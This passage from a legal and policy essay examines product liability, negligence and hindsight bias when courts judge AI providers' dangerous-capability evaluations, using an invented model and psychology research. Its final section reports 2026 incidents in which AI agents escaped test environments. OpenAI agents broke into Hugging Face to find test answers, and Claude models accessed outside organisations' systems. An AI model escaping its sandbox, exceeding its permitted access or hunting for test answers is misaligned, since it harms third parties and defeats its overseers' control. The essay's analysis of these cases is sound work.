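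It gave three reasons. Manufacturers can insure against unknown dangers and include the cost in their prices, while injured workers cannot. Juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have discovered decades earlier. And the state of the art depends partly on how much manufacturers spend on safety research, so an industry that did little research would otherwise benefit from its own ignorance.

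The last reason applies especially strongly to frontier models. Their developers employ many of the people who work on elicitation, control access to the best models, and decide which methods to publish. If they halved their research on cyber tests, better methods would arrive later and the developers could defend outdated evaluations for longer.

Two years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court limited its *Beshada* ruling to the circumstances of that case. *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) concerned Declomycin, an antibiotic that had permanently discoloured a child's teeth. The court held that a manufacturer's duty to warn generally depends on what it knew or should have known when it distributed the product. It observed that a warning about an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing".

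Under *Feldman*, a manufacturer must still have the knowledge of an expert, keep up with scientific advances and, where appropriate, test its product. Complaints from enough doctors may be reason to warn even before there are conclusive studies. The manufacturer also has the burden of proving that the information was not reasonably available, since it knows the field better than the injured person does.

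The trial court in *Feldman* wrongly judged the company by what it knew in 1960, when the child first took the drug. She kept taking it until the end of 1963. In November 1962 the company wrote to the US drug regulator proposing a warning about discoloured teeth, but it did not add the warning to Declomycin's literature until December 1963. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that, whatever the company knew in 1960, it was at least responsible for making the discolouration worse by selling the drug without a warning after it knew of the danger.

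A model that customers use over the internet resembles a drug that its manufacturer keeps selling. The provider of the invented model supplies it again every day, so what the provider knows in June counts for what it supplies in June. The provider can rely on the release date only for the early months.

### Duties after sale

A manufacturer may also have duties towards people who already have the product. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that knowledge gained after sale may oblige a manufacturer to take reasonable steps to notify buyers. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 1998, turns this into a test with four conditions. A seller must warn after sale if:

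1. it knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
2. it can identify the people to warn, and they are probably unaware of the risk;
3. it can reach them effectively and they can act on the warning;
4. the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The test suits an ordinary product whose owner wants to avoid harm. Warning an attacker who misuses a model would be pointless or even harmful, and there may be millions of possible victims. The provider could usefully warn power companies and other likely targets, but restricting the model would be the most effective response. Section 11 of the *Restatement* makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall, or if the seller has started one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. If the provider still supplies the model, however, a claimant can rely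 on that continuing supply instead of a duty to recall.

German law includes a broader duty to monitor products. In two 1981 fungicide cases, the Federal Court of Justice held that manufacturers must watch for dangers after sale, including by following scientific literature and conferences. In 1986 it extended the duty to accessories made by other companies, after a rider died on a Honda motorcycle fitted with another firm's fairing. By analogy, a model provider would have to read new work on elicitation and watch what happens when people connect its model to popular outside tools. The duty does not always require a manufacturer to repair or replace the product. In 2008 the court held that a manufacturer of hospital-style beds did not have to pay for retrofitting them, since a warning could be enough.

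### Whether a poor evaluation is a defect

A poor evaluation is not in itself a defect, because how well a provider tests a model does not determine whether the model is safe. But the quality of the evaluation can decide a case in other ways.

Under Article 10 of the new directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A claimant could argue that a breach of the evaluation duty in Article 55 of the AI Act triggers this presumption. The provider could answer that Article 55 regulates the provider's conduct, while the presumption concerns the product. That answer is plausible because the example in the recitals is a product that lacks a legally required logging function, which is a feature of the product itself, but no court has settled the point. If the claimant is right, the reading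 of Article 55 affects compensation as well as fines. On the test-date reading, the December evaluation would not create a presumption of defect, but ignoring the May paper might create one.

Once a claim is plausible, the claimant can demand relevant evidence, such as test plans and transcripts, and may require the provider to compile documents that do not yet exist. If the provider fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect. Complete records would also help the provider prove what was and was not discoverable, as the development risk defence requires.

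In a negligence case, the conduct at issue is often the evaluation itself. The claimant must prove both that it was careless and that a careful evaluation would have prevented the harm. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the master of one tug testified that he would have sought shelter if he had heard the forecast. A safety framework can provide the same kind of evidence. By setting a threshold of 50% in advance, the provider in effect stated what it would do at a score of 55%, and could hardly claim in court that the result would have made no difference. Its choice to test for cyber-attacks also makes it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen such misuse.

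### Models behind an API and models with released weights

A provider can offer a model through an API, which lets customers use it on the provider's servers, or release the weights for anyone to download. With an API, the provider can change safeguards for everyone within hours. It also retains control of the model under the new directive, supplies the model anew each day, and can usually identify its customers.

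After releasing weights, the provider can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. On a literal reading of Article 4(5), the ability to publish new versions might count as control. But under recital 51, a manufacturer is not liable for a missing update if it could not control the installation, as when an owner ignores the update, and an attacker would ignore it too. Courts may therefore decide that the provider's control over released weights ends at or near the release date, which would make the May 2027 paper irrelevant to the case.

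This sets an earlier cut-off for releasing weights, the form of release that the provider can control less. Releasing weights is not necessarily legally safer, however, because people are entitled to expect more safety on the day of release when the provider knows that it cannot correct a mistake later. The uncertainty at release therefore counts against the provider.

The directive exempts free and open-source software, including AI models, if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would probably qualify. A company would not qualify if it charged for the model or used it to collect personal data for purposes such as advertising. A company that builds an exempt model into a commercial product can be liable for the model's defects instead of the original developer.

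### The invented model in court

Suppose the provider offers the model through an API. It tested the model well in December 2026 but ignored the May paper, and someone injured in the attack brings a claim against it. The table covers a claimant who can prove damage, causation and, where the rule requires it, a defect.

| Rule | Knowledge that counts | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 directive, if it applied | January 2027 | The provider has a defence unless existing knowledge could have revealed the defect |
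| 2024 directive | January to November 2027 | No defence, because the defect was discoverable from May |
| Negligence, as in *Roe* | The date of each decision | No fault at release, probable fault from the summer |
| *Beshada* | Irrelevant | Liable if the model was unsafe without a warning |
| *Feldman* | Each date of supply | Liable for supplying the model without a warning after it should have known |
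| German duty to monitor | Every month after release | Probably liable for failing to respond |

If the provider had instead retested in June and added strong safeguards, which the attacker then defeated, it would have a good defence to the negligence claims. It could still lose under the 2024 directive, because a product can be defective without the provider being at fault. If no better method had appeared before the attack, the provider would probably escape negligence liability and could rely on the development risk defence, but it would still be liable under *Beshada*.

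If the provider had released the weights in January, the claimant would also have to address causation. An attacker who downloaded the model in February would still have the old version, whatever the provider did in June. The claim would then depend on the decision to release, and on whether a 20-point margin was reasonable for a model that the provider could never recall.

Time limits would not prevent a judgment in 2030. Under the 2024 directive, the injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after release, in January 2037. If the September tools amount to a substantial modification, a new ten-year period for the modified model runs until September 2037. The Code requires records of the original release to be kept only until January 2037 at least,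 eight months before that period ends.

### Proposals for frontier developers

Legal scholars disagree about whether the date of knowledge should matter for the most capable models. Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues at the research organisation RAND concluded in 2024 that American developers face considerable liability under existing law, especially if they release models without industry-leading safety practices. On that view, negligence law gives developers a reason to keep their evaluations current, and the reference date moves forward as the leading companies' practices improve.

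Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in the same year that negligence liability is not enough, because a developer can take every precaution a court would recognise and still impose a large risk on the public. Weil wants courts to treat advanced AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that a company is liable for the harm it causes however careful it was. Weil would also allow punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, since no company could pay for the catastrophe itself.

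This approach would spare courts most of the argument over what developers could have known, and it would encourage developers to look for hidden abilities before anyone else does. But it would hold careful and careless developers equally liable for the same harm, so regulators would still need a separate rule for deciding whether an evaluation was good enough. Under Weil's proposal, the provider of the hypothetical model would owe compensation for the November attack even if nobody had published the better method until 2030.

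## Hindsight bias when an evaluation is judged after harm

Unless the law makes developers pay regardless of fault, somebody has to decide whether an evaluation was good enough when the developer ran it. For the invented model, a regulator or court will do this in 2030, knowing about the better method of May 2027 and the attack six months later. Psychologists have found that such knowledge changes how people judge earlier decisions, even when they try to ignore it. A court could name December 2026 as the reference date and still unknowingly hold the provider to what people learned afterwards.

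### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event, once it has happened, as more likely or more predictable than it was beforehand. The review *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before the event. A judge with this bias would overestimate how probable an attack had looked in December 2026. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its consequences, and it can occur even when people know exactly how likely those consequences were. A judge with outcome bias might accept that the attack had looked 1% likely and still think worse of the provider because it happened.

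Good evidence about how likely an event was beforehand can correct hindsight bias, but it does little about outcome bias. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016), an essay on how courts should treat outcomes, notes that most experiments do not separate the two biases. People with hindsight bias may overestimate how likely the event was, how likely they would have thought it was, or how easily someone else could have foreseen it. Negligence law depends mostly on what someone else could have foreseen.

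### Experiments with students and doctors

Research on hindsight bias began with Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Groups of 80 to 100 students at Israeli universities read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes. Some students did not learn how the event ended, while the others read that one of the four had occurred, which was often untrue. All of them then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

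In all 24 comparisons, students who believed that an outcome had occurred gave it a higher average probability than those who didn't know the outcome, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, the average probability given to a British victory rose from 33.8% to 57.2%. Learning of an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed improbable.

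Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, or to guess how people who did not know it had answered. In both cases, students overestimated how likely the reported outcome would have seemed.

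Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, looked for the same effect in a negligence case. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city could employ an operator in winter, for $100,000 a year, to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cause $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. The rest heard it at a trial, after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city decided.

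At the planning meeting, 6 of 25 students (24%) wanted the operator. After the flood, 15 of 26 (57.7%) held the city liable for not having one. The difference in setting may explain part of the gap, since a trial invites people to assign blame and a planning meeting does not. But as Kamin and Rachlinski point out, a real defendant faces the same change of setting. The students also decided alone, whereas a jury would deliberate.

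Experts judging their own field show a similar effect. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 practising anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient had suffered a temporary or permanent injury. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points when they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one.

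Every patient in that study was harmed, so the study measured the effect of the harm's severity. By analogy, reviewers would judge the invented model's December test more harshly if the attack had blacked out a city for a month rather than an hour, even though the test would be the same.

### Judges

Professional judges have more practice than students at setting information aside. In 2001, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich published an experiment with 165 American federal magistrate judges, which they summarise in *Blinking on the Bench* (2007). The judges read about a prisoner who had appealed after a court dismissed his lawsuit and punished him for bringing it. The researchers told each judge one of three results of the appeal and then asked which of the three had been most likely.

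| Result the judges learned | Number of judges | Share who called it the most likely | Share in the other two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment upheld | 54 | 81.5% | 40.4% and 27.8% |
| Punishment cancelled | 54 | 51.9% | 21.1% and 11.1% |
| Lighter punishment ordered | 57 | 38.6% | 20.4% and 7.4% |

The percentages in the third column add up to 172, but they would have added up to about 100 if knowing the result had made no difference.

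In another of their experiments, judges showed no statistically significant hindsight bias. In the scenario, a police officer outside a rock concert thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine near a parked car. When asked in advance for a warrant to search the car, 23.9% of judges found sufficient grounds. Other judges learned that the officer had searched without a warrant and found ten pounds of the drug and a murder weapon, and 27.7% of them ruled that he had sufficient grounds for the search. A later study of 900 judges, which Wittlin cites, also found no effect of hindsight on rulings about searches.

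Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the detailed rules on police searches prompted judges to reason step by step, while the appeal question left them to rely on intuition. If that is right, judges are most vulnerable to hindsight bias when they apply an open standard such as "state of the art". Narrower questions might help. Before asking whether the test was good enough, a court could ask which elicitation methods researchers had published by December 2026, what they cost, and which the provider had tried.

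The evidence on whether hindsight biases judges' decisions about negligence is mixed. In one experiment that Wittlin describes, a third of mock jurors thought in advance that a railway should stop using a hazardous track, and two-thirds called the railway reckless after an accident. Among judges, the shares were 15% and 25%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016), in *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, did find the bias when judges assessed negligence in a criminal case. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, conclude from a wide range of studies that factors outside the law influence judges too.

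### How large and how reliable the effect is

The average effect of hindsight bias across many studies is modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations between the judgments of people who knew the outcome and those who did not. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35. With a difference of 0.39, roughly 65% of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who does not.

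Hindsight bias has a modest effect on average, but it can still decide a close case. Wittlin quotes an estimate from the 1991 analysis that the bias changes the decisions of at most 7–27% of people who judge an unfamiliar kind of case. It usually doesn't change the verdict in a clear case. For instance, 9% of mock jurors blamed a therapist for failing to restrain a patient, and learning that the patient had become violent raised that share only to 24%. A provider that ran no cyber tests would lose with or without hindsight. Hindsight matters most for a provider like the invented one, which tested well but had reason to doubt its safety margin.

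Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also found that familiarity with a task affects the size of the bias. This may be a reason for a specialist regulator, which reviews evaluations all year, to assess them before they reach a court, which rarely sees one.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated one of Fischhoff's experiments with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. They also repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, with 608 people and found a difference of 0.40. But an online atlas of replications of Fischhoff's study lists two failures, by Pinto in 2024 and by Seda and colleagues in 2025, both of which added questions about depression. These two failures do not outweigh the meta-analyses, but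 they are a reason not to assume that every judge will be biased in every case.

Real verdicts are harder to interpret than experiments. In 2009 a group of scientists and a former official assessed the risk of an earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Six days later an earthquake killed about 300 people, and in 2012 a court sentenced the group to six years in prison for manslaughter. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, thinks the court credited them with more knowledge than they could have had. However, prosecutors had accused them of giving false reassurance, which a court can criticise without hindsight. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014. Nobody can know how much the deaths influenced the first verdict, because the trial can't be rerun without the earthquake.

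### Choosing ten tests out of forty

A provider has to choose among many possible tests before an evaluation. Investigators look for the one that would have revealed the danger after an attack has happened, when it is easy to forget why the provider chose others. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the Pearl Harbor attack whom Fischhoff quotes, observed that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear", but that beforehand it is obscure and has conflicting meanings.

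Suppose the provider of the invented model has 40 candidate tests for dangerous cyber abilities in December 2026. Each costs $100,000, and the budget is $1 million, so the provider can run ten. Its staff estimate that ten of the tests each have a 6% chance of revealing a danger that no other test would reveal, and that the other thirty have a 2% chance each. The provider sensibly runs the ten better tests. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the omitted tests would have revealed a danger is

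1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%.

Almost half the time, even a provider that makes the best possible choice will leave out a test that would have found something. After the attack, investigators identify that test, which was on the provider's own list, would have cost $100,000 and might have prevented the harm. It is much harder to keep in mind the other 29 tests that looked just as unpromising. To be sure of including the right one, the provider would have had to run all 30, for another $3 million.

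The bias can also reverse the verdict on a single test. Suppose finding the weakness would prevent $3 million of expected harm, after allowing for the chance that nobody would ever have exploited it. In December the omitted test was worth 2% of $3 million, or $60,000, which is less than it cost. If learning what happened doubles the apparent odds, as it did on average for Fischhoff's students, the test seems to have had a 3.9% chance of finding the danger. It then appears to have been worth about $118,000, and leaving it out looks negligent. The largest effect in that experiment multiplied the odds by 3.5, which would raise the apparent chance to 6.7%, higher than for any test the provider ran.

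These figures only illustrate the mechanism, since the outcomes in Fischhoff's experiment had seemed at least 6% likely beforehand. They also depend on the provider's estimates being honest and competent. A reviewer should check those estimates against what others believed in December 2026, because a provider could justify omitting almost any test by giving it a low enough chance.

### Reading a later method back into the earlier period

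All 40 tests in the example existed in December, but the May 2027 method did not. People who have seen that method work may still feel that any competent tester would have thought of it. Patent law has the same difficulty, because an inventor cannot patent something that was obvious at the time. In an experiment by Gregory Mandel that Wittlin cites, mock jurors who knew the solution to a technical problem were more likely to call it obvious than those who had seen only the problem.

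An expert can know about a method without knowing about the harm. An expert in 2030 who had never heard of the attack would still have used the May 2027 method and its successors for years, and would find it hard to imagine working without them.

In patent cases, American courts partly correct for hindsight by looking at what other people did. If several skilled teams had tried to solve the same problem and failed, the solution was probably not obvious. A court judging the December test could ask how many groups were trying to improve cyber elicitation that winter, and how long they took. If five well-funded teams worked on it and none found the method before May, it would be hard to call the provider careless for missing it. If two of them found it independently within a week of starting, a claimant would have a better argument. The comparison works less well for methods that developers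 keep secret, since a court may not know who had already succeeded.

### Warnings and better instructions

Warning jurors about hindsight bias is the easiest safeguard, but it has the worst record. Kamin and Rachlinski played a third group a version of the trial in which the judge warned that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked jurors to think of other ways events could have turned out. Of these 25 students, 14 (56%) held the city liable, almost the same share as without the warning. Fischhoff concludes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might have one.

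Asking people to do something specific has worked better. In one study that Wittlin describes, mock jurors judged an auditor who had called a company stable six months before it failed. Those who first estimated the probability of two ways the company could have survived were more lenient. Asking for a long list of alternatives, however, can make the bias worse. In another study, a defence lawyer urged some mock jurors to focus on the time before the outcome. Of those who heard this argument, 37% found negligence, compared with 57% of those who did not hear it and 29% of people who did not know the outcome.

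Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, compared three remedies for hindsight bias in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In their main story, a farmer spends the money for flood barriers on new kitchens for her workers. In one version nothing happens, and in the other a flood kills three people. People who read the version with the flood thought a flood had been more probable and the farmer more negligent than people who read the other version did.

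Asking readers for a probability before they learned the ending helped only slightly. Showing them both possible endings before telling them which had occurred removed most of the difference in perceived probability and negligence. Expert testimony that the chance of a flood that year had been 5% worked best. Readers of the two versions then gave almost the same probabilities, and the difference in negligence was no longer statistically significant. They still blamed the farmer more and wanted a harsher punishment when there had been a flood, so the expert's figure corrected hindsight bias better than outcome bias.

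The wording of the question put to jurors also matters. In separate experiments, Kneer found that ordinary people's idea of acting "reasonably" depends on the outcome. A juror asked whether the provider acted reasonably may therefore count the attack against it, even without misjudging how likely the attack had been. A court could reduce this effect by asking jurors to decide specific facts, such as whether a particular elicitation method was available in December 2026.

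### Splitting the trial

A court can also keep the outcome from jurors until they have judged the conduct, usually by having them decide liability before they hear how badly the claimant suffered. Wittlin reports that in one federal court in Illinois, defendants won about a third of ordinary trials but more than half of trials split this way. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but experiments with mock jurors had similar results. In one, jurors who heard about the defendant's conduct but not the injuries judged the conduct less negligent.

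Splitting a trial seldom hides from jurors that something went wrong, because otherwise there would be no claim, and a widely reported cyber-attack would be impossible to hide. Legal scholars have proposed a different split for cases with a few clear options, and it suits evaluations better. Jurors would first see the provider's 40 candidate tests, with their costs and the information available in December 2026, and decide which selections would have been acceptable. They would learn which ten tests the provider had run only after making that decision. They might still know about the attack, but they could not tailor the standard to the provider's choice.

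### Experts who do not know the outcome

Hiding the harm from expert reviewers would keep it from biasing them. The gap of about 30 points among Caplan and colleagues' anaesthetists shows how much difference this could make, though only indirectly, because the study varied the outcome rather than hiding it. A regulator could remove the names from the invented model's test plan and send it to reviewers with plans for similar models that had caused no harm. Comparison seems to help even when people know the outcomes. When Kneer and Skoczeń showed the same people both versions of the flood story, about 80% judged the farmer equally negligent in each.

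Experts reviewing the evaluation in 2030 could be kept from learning about the attack, but they would still know about the three years of research since the evaluation. The AI Office could avoid both sources of hindsight by asking outside experts to grade a sample of evaluations within weeks of each release. If the sample included the invented model's evaluation, a court in 2030 would have an independent opinion from early 2027. The grading would cost money, and most grades would never matter in court, but they would also help the Office see which providers were falling behind.

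### Deference to custom

An advantage of industry custom is that it forms before anyone knows which company will have an accident. According to Wittlin, Jeffrey Rachlinski has proposed that courts accept compliance with custom as a defence when there is evidence that an industry's norms match reasonable care. American courts go further in protecting company directors. Under the business judgment rule, they do not hold directors liable for negligent business decisions and intervene only in cases of bad faith.

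For frontier models, industry custom is too weak to serve as a full defence. A handful of companies set it, five of the eight that the Future of Life Institute compared reported no special elicitation methods, and *The T.J. Hooper* allows a court to find a whole industry careless. Custom is more useful as evidence of what was feasible, because developers who ran a test before anyone knew it would matter chose it without hindsight.

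Lowering the standard of care does not reliably solve the problem either. *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025) analyses mathematically how auditors respond when they expect biased judges. Auditors tend to take too much care, and neither capping their liability nor holding them liable only for gross negligence is generally an efficient remedy. Model providers are in a similar position, though some extra care may be welcome where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on third parties.

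### Rule 407 and later improvements

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant in an American federal court cannot prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning by pointing to a measure, taken after the injury, that would have made the injury less likely. The claimant can still use the measure for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes this. Without the rule, companies might put off repairs for fear of appearing to admit fault.

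The rule also guards against misreading a safety measure adopted after an accident. Wittlin notes that the defendant may have already known the measure was necessary, or may only have changed its estimate of the risk because of the accident. If the provider of the invented model introduced monthly retests in December 2027, a jury could easily take this as proof that the provider should have been running them all along.

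Rule 407 would keep out little of the evidence that makes the December 2026 test look bad. It does not cover the May 2027 paper, which other people wrote before the attack. Federal courts have also generally treated tests and investigations after an accident as outside the rule, because they analyse a problem rather than fix it. If the provider retested the model a week after the attack and it scored 55%, the claimant could probably use that score as evidence, but not the safeguards that followed. This gives the provider a reason to fix the model without measuring it, which would deprive others of a result they could learn from.

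Exclusion also works only if the person deciding the case never learns of the evidence. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski found that judges struggled to disregard information they had seen. The European Commission both investigates providers and decides on fines, so it would have seen the later measures before it judged the earlier ones.

### Dated records

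Records made at the time are the most promising safeguard because, like the expert in the flood experiment, they provide an estimate of the risk that does not depend on the outcome. They also protect against faulty memory. An engineer who testifies in 2030 about what the team believed in December 2026 may be sincere and still wrong, as Fischhoff's students were wrong about what they would have thought.

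Signatories of the EU Code of Practice already have to keep evaluation records for ten years and, under Measure 10.1, their reasons for choosing particular methods. Other records that the Code requires would help too. When signatories change their safety framework, they must record the date, what they changed and why. They must also estimate in the framework when their models will pass the highest risk tier those models have reached so far, and set out the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. Samwald and colleagues explain in recital (j) that providers cannot put such records together later because the relevant information may be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time a provider learns of an incident.

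For the invented model, the most useful record would be the full list of 40 tests, with the cost and estimated value of each and the reasons for leaving out 30. A record of only the 10 tests the provider ran would show that they were sensible, but not what the provider gave up to run them. The provider should keep rejected suggestions for the same reason. Suppose an engineer wrote in December 2026 that the team should try something close to the May 2027 method. That message looks like an ignored warning on its own, but it is much weaker evidence of carelessness in a file with 300 other suggestions, most of which led nowhere.

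A provider could write its records to impress a future judge, or change them after an incident. A Model Report is harder to change because the AI Office receives a copy around the time of release. The Office also receives reports from other signatories. By comparing those from late 2026 and early 2027, it could reconstruct what the leading developers were doing, including methods they had not published. These reports would be better evidence of the state of the art in December 2026 than experts' recollections in 2030. They would still omit methods that a developer had found but not used in a reported evaluation, so investigators would also need the developers' internal research notes.

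Records cannot help much if nobody made an honest estimate. The expert in the flood story could give a figure of 5%, and a real expert could derive one from decades of river levels. Nobody has comparable data on the chance that an elicitation method will soon add 25 points to a model's score. A provider can still write down a range and explain it, for example by citing how much earlier methods had added to similar models' scores. A court could then ask whether the range was defensible when the provider wrote it, even if the true figure fell outside it.

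### Whether protection from hindsight rewards ignorance

All of these safeguards somewhat favour the developer, and a serious argument against them resembles the one the court accepted in *Beshada*. If a developer reads little research, considers few tests and writes nothing down, a court that looks only at what the developer knew in December 2026 will find little to criticise. On this view, the threat of a harsh judgment afterwards is useful because it gives developers a reason to look for dangers they would prefer not to find.

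Foresight may also be the wrong benchmark, because, as Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge, people may underestimate the chance of things that have not happened yet. The students at the planning meeting may have underestimated the risk of a flood, in which case those at the trial were partly correcting that error. Developers under pressure to release a model have a motive to make the same mistake.

Wittlin adds that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision, because bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good ones do. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often they do. In the example of the 40 tests, a careful provider has a 45% chance of leaving out a test that would have found a danger, and a careless provider that runs ten of the weaker tests and none of the better ones has a 64% chance. If a quarter of all providers are careless, learning that an omitted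 test would have found the danger raises the probability that this provider was careless from 25% to 32%, which is useful evidence but far from proof.

People tend to draw much stronger conclusions than that. Guthrie and colleagues gave judges a case in which a barrel had fallen from a warehouse and injured a passer-by. Workers secured one barrel in a thousand carelessly. Carelessly secured barrels came loose 90% of the time, and the others 1% of the time. The probability that carelessness had caused the accident was therefore only 8.3%, because properly secured barrels were so much more common. About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0–25%, but about as many chose 76–100%.

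The best reply to the argument about ignorance is that fixing a date does not have to limit the standard to what the developer knew on that date. Under a standard like the one in *Feldman*, the court assumes that the developer had read the research, so a developer gains nothing by not reading it. If the developer kept no record of which tests it had considered, the court can presume that it did not consider the ones that a careful developer would have.

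Hindsight is also a poor way to punish wilful ignorance, because it can penalise the more diligent company more heavily. A provider that listed 40 tests and explained why it dropped 30 gives investigators a written record of every test it decided not to run, while a provider that thought of only 10 leaves no such record. If courts treat every dropped test as a missed warning, lawyers will advise developers to keep their lists short. A regulator worried about over-optimism can instead require a larger safety margin before release, which applies to every provider and not only to those whose models later cause harm.

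## The 2026 agent incidents as a first test

In the invented case, the provider's test causes no harm, but an attacker uses the released model to cause harm months later. In the first real cases to reach the EU's AI Office, the harm occurred during testing. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during cyber evaluations in the first seven months of 2026. Regulators and courts now have to judge what the companies should have done before they knew about the break-ins.

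### What happened

OpenAI's models were working as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they left a test environment that should have had no internet access. From 10 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for the test's answers. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. About 700 agents were involved, according to California's complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. It announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its own role on 21 July.

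That announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model were each responsible for one incident. An outside company had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left the models with internet access that Anthropic did not know about. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

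### The AI Office's requests

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The evaluation duty in Article 55 begins to apply |
| January 2026 | The earliest known Anthropic incident occurs |
| Late May 2026 | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet without permission |
| 10 July 2026 | OpenAI's agents begin to break into Hugging Face |
| 21 and 30 July 2026 | OpenAI, then Anthropic, announces what happened |
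| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine providers |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first requests for information |
| October 2026 | News of requests about the incidents becomes public |
| 4 December 2026 | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations are in preparation |

The AI Office sent its requests of 24 August to providers of general-purpose models, and asked those whose models pose systemic risk additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed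 over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also wanted information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

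As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources expected one in December or January, but a spokesperson said only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies". In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called for full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves.

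### Whether the Act reaches a model under test

Article 2(8) excludes testing from the Act until a model is on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers therefore argue that the Act does not cover the incidents. Bloomberg's sources, however, said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Virkkunen has not directly addressed the exemption in her reported statements, but she said the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to enforce the Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an article on a small news site.

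The answer may differ by model. The case for the exemption is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which OpenAI (2026) called an internal prototype that it had never intended for public release and had since deactivated. However, a coalition of US state attorneys general said OpenAI had "released" the model, according to the Office of Attorney General Sunday's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Commission's best reply would be that, under its broad view of the model lifecycle, it could treat the prototype and a released model as one model if both came from the same pre-training run.

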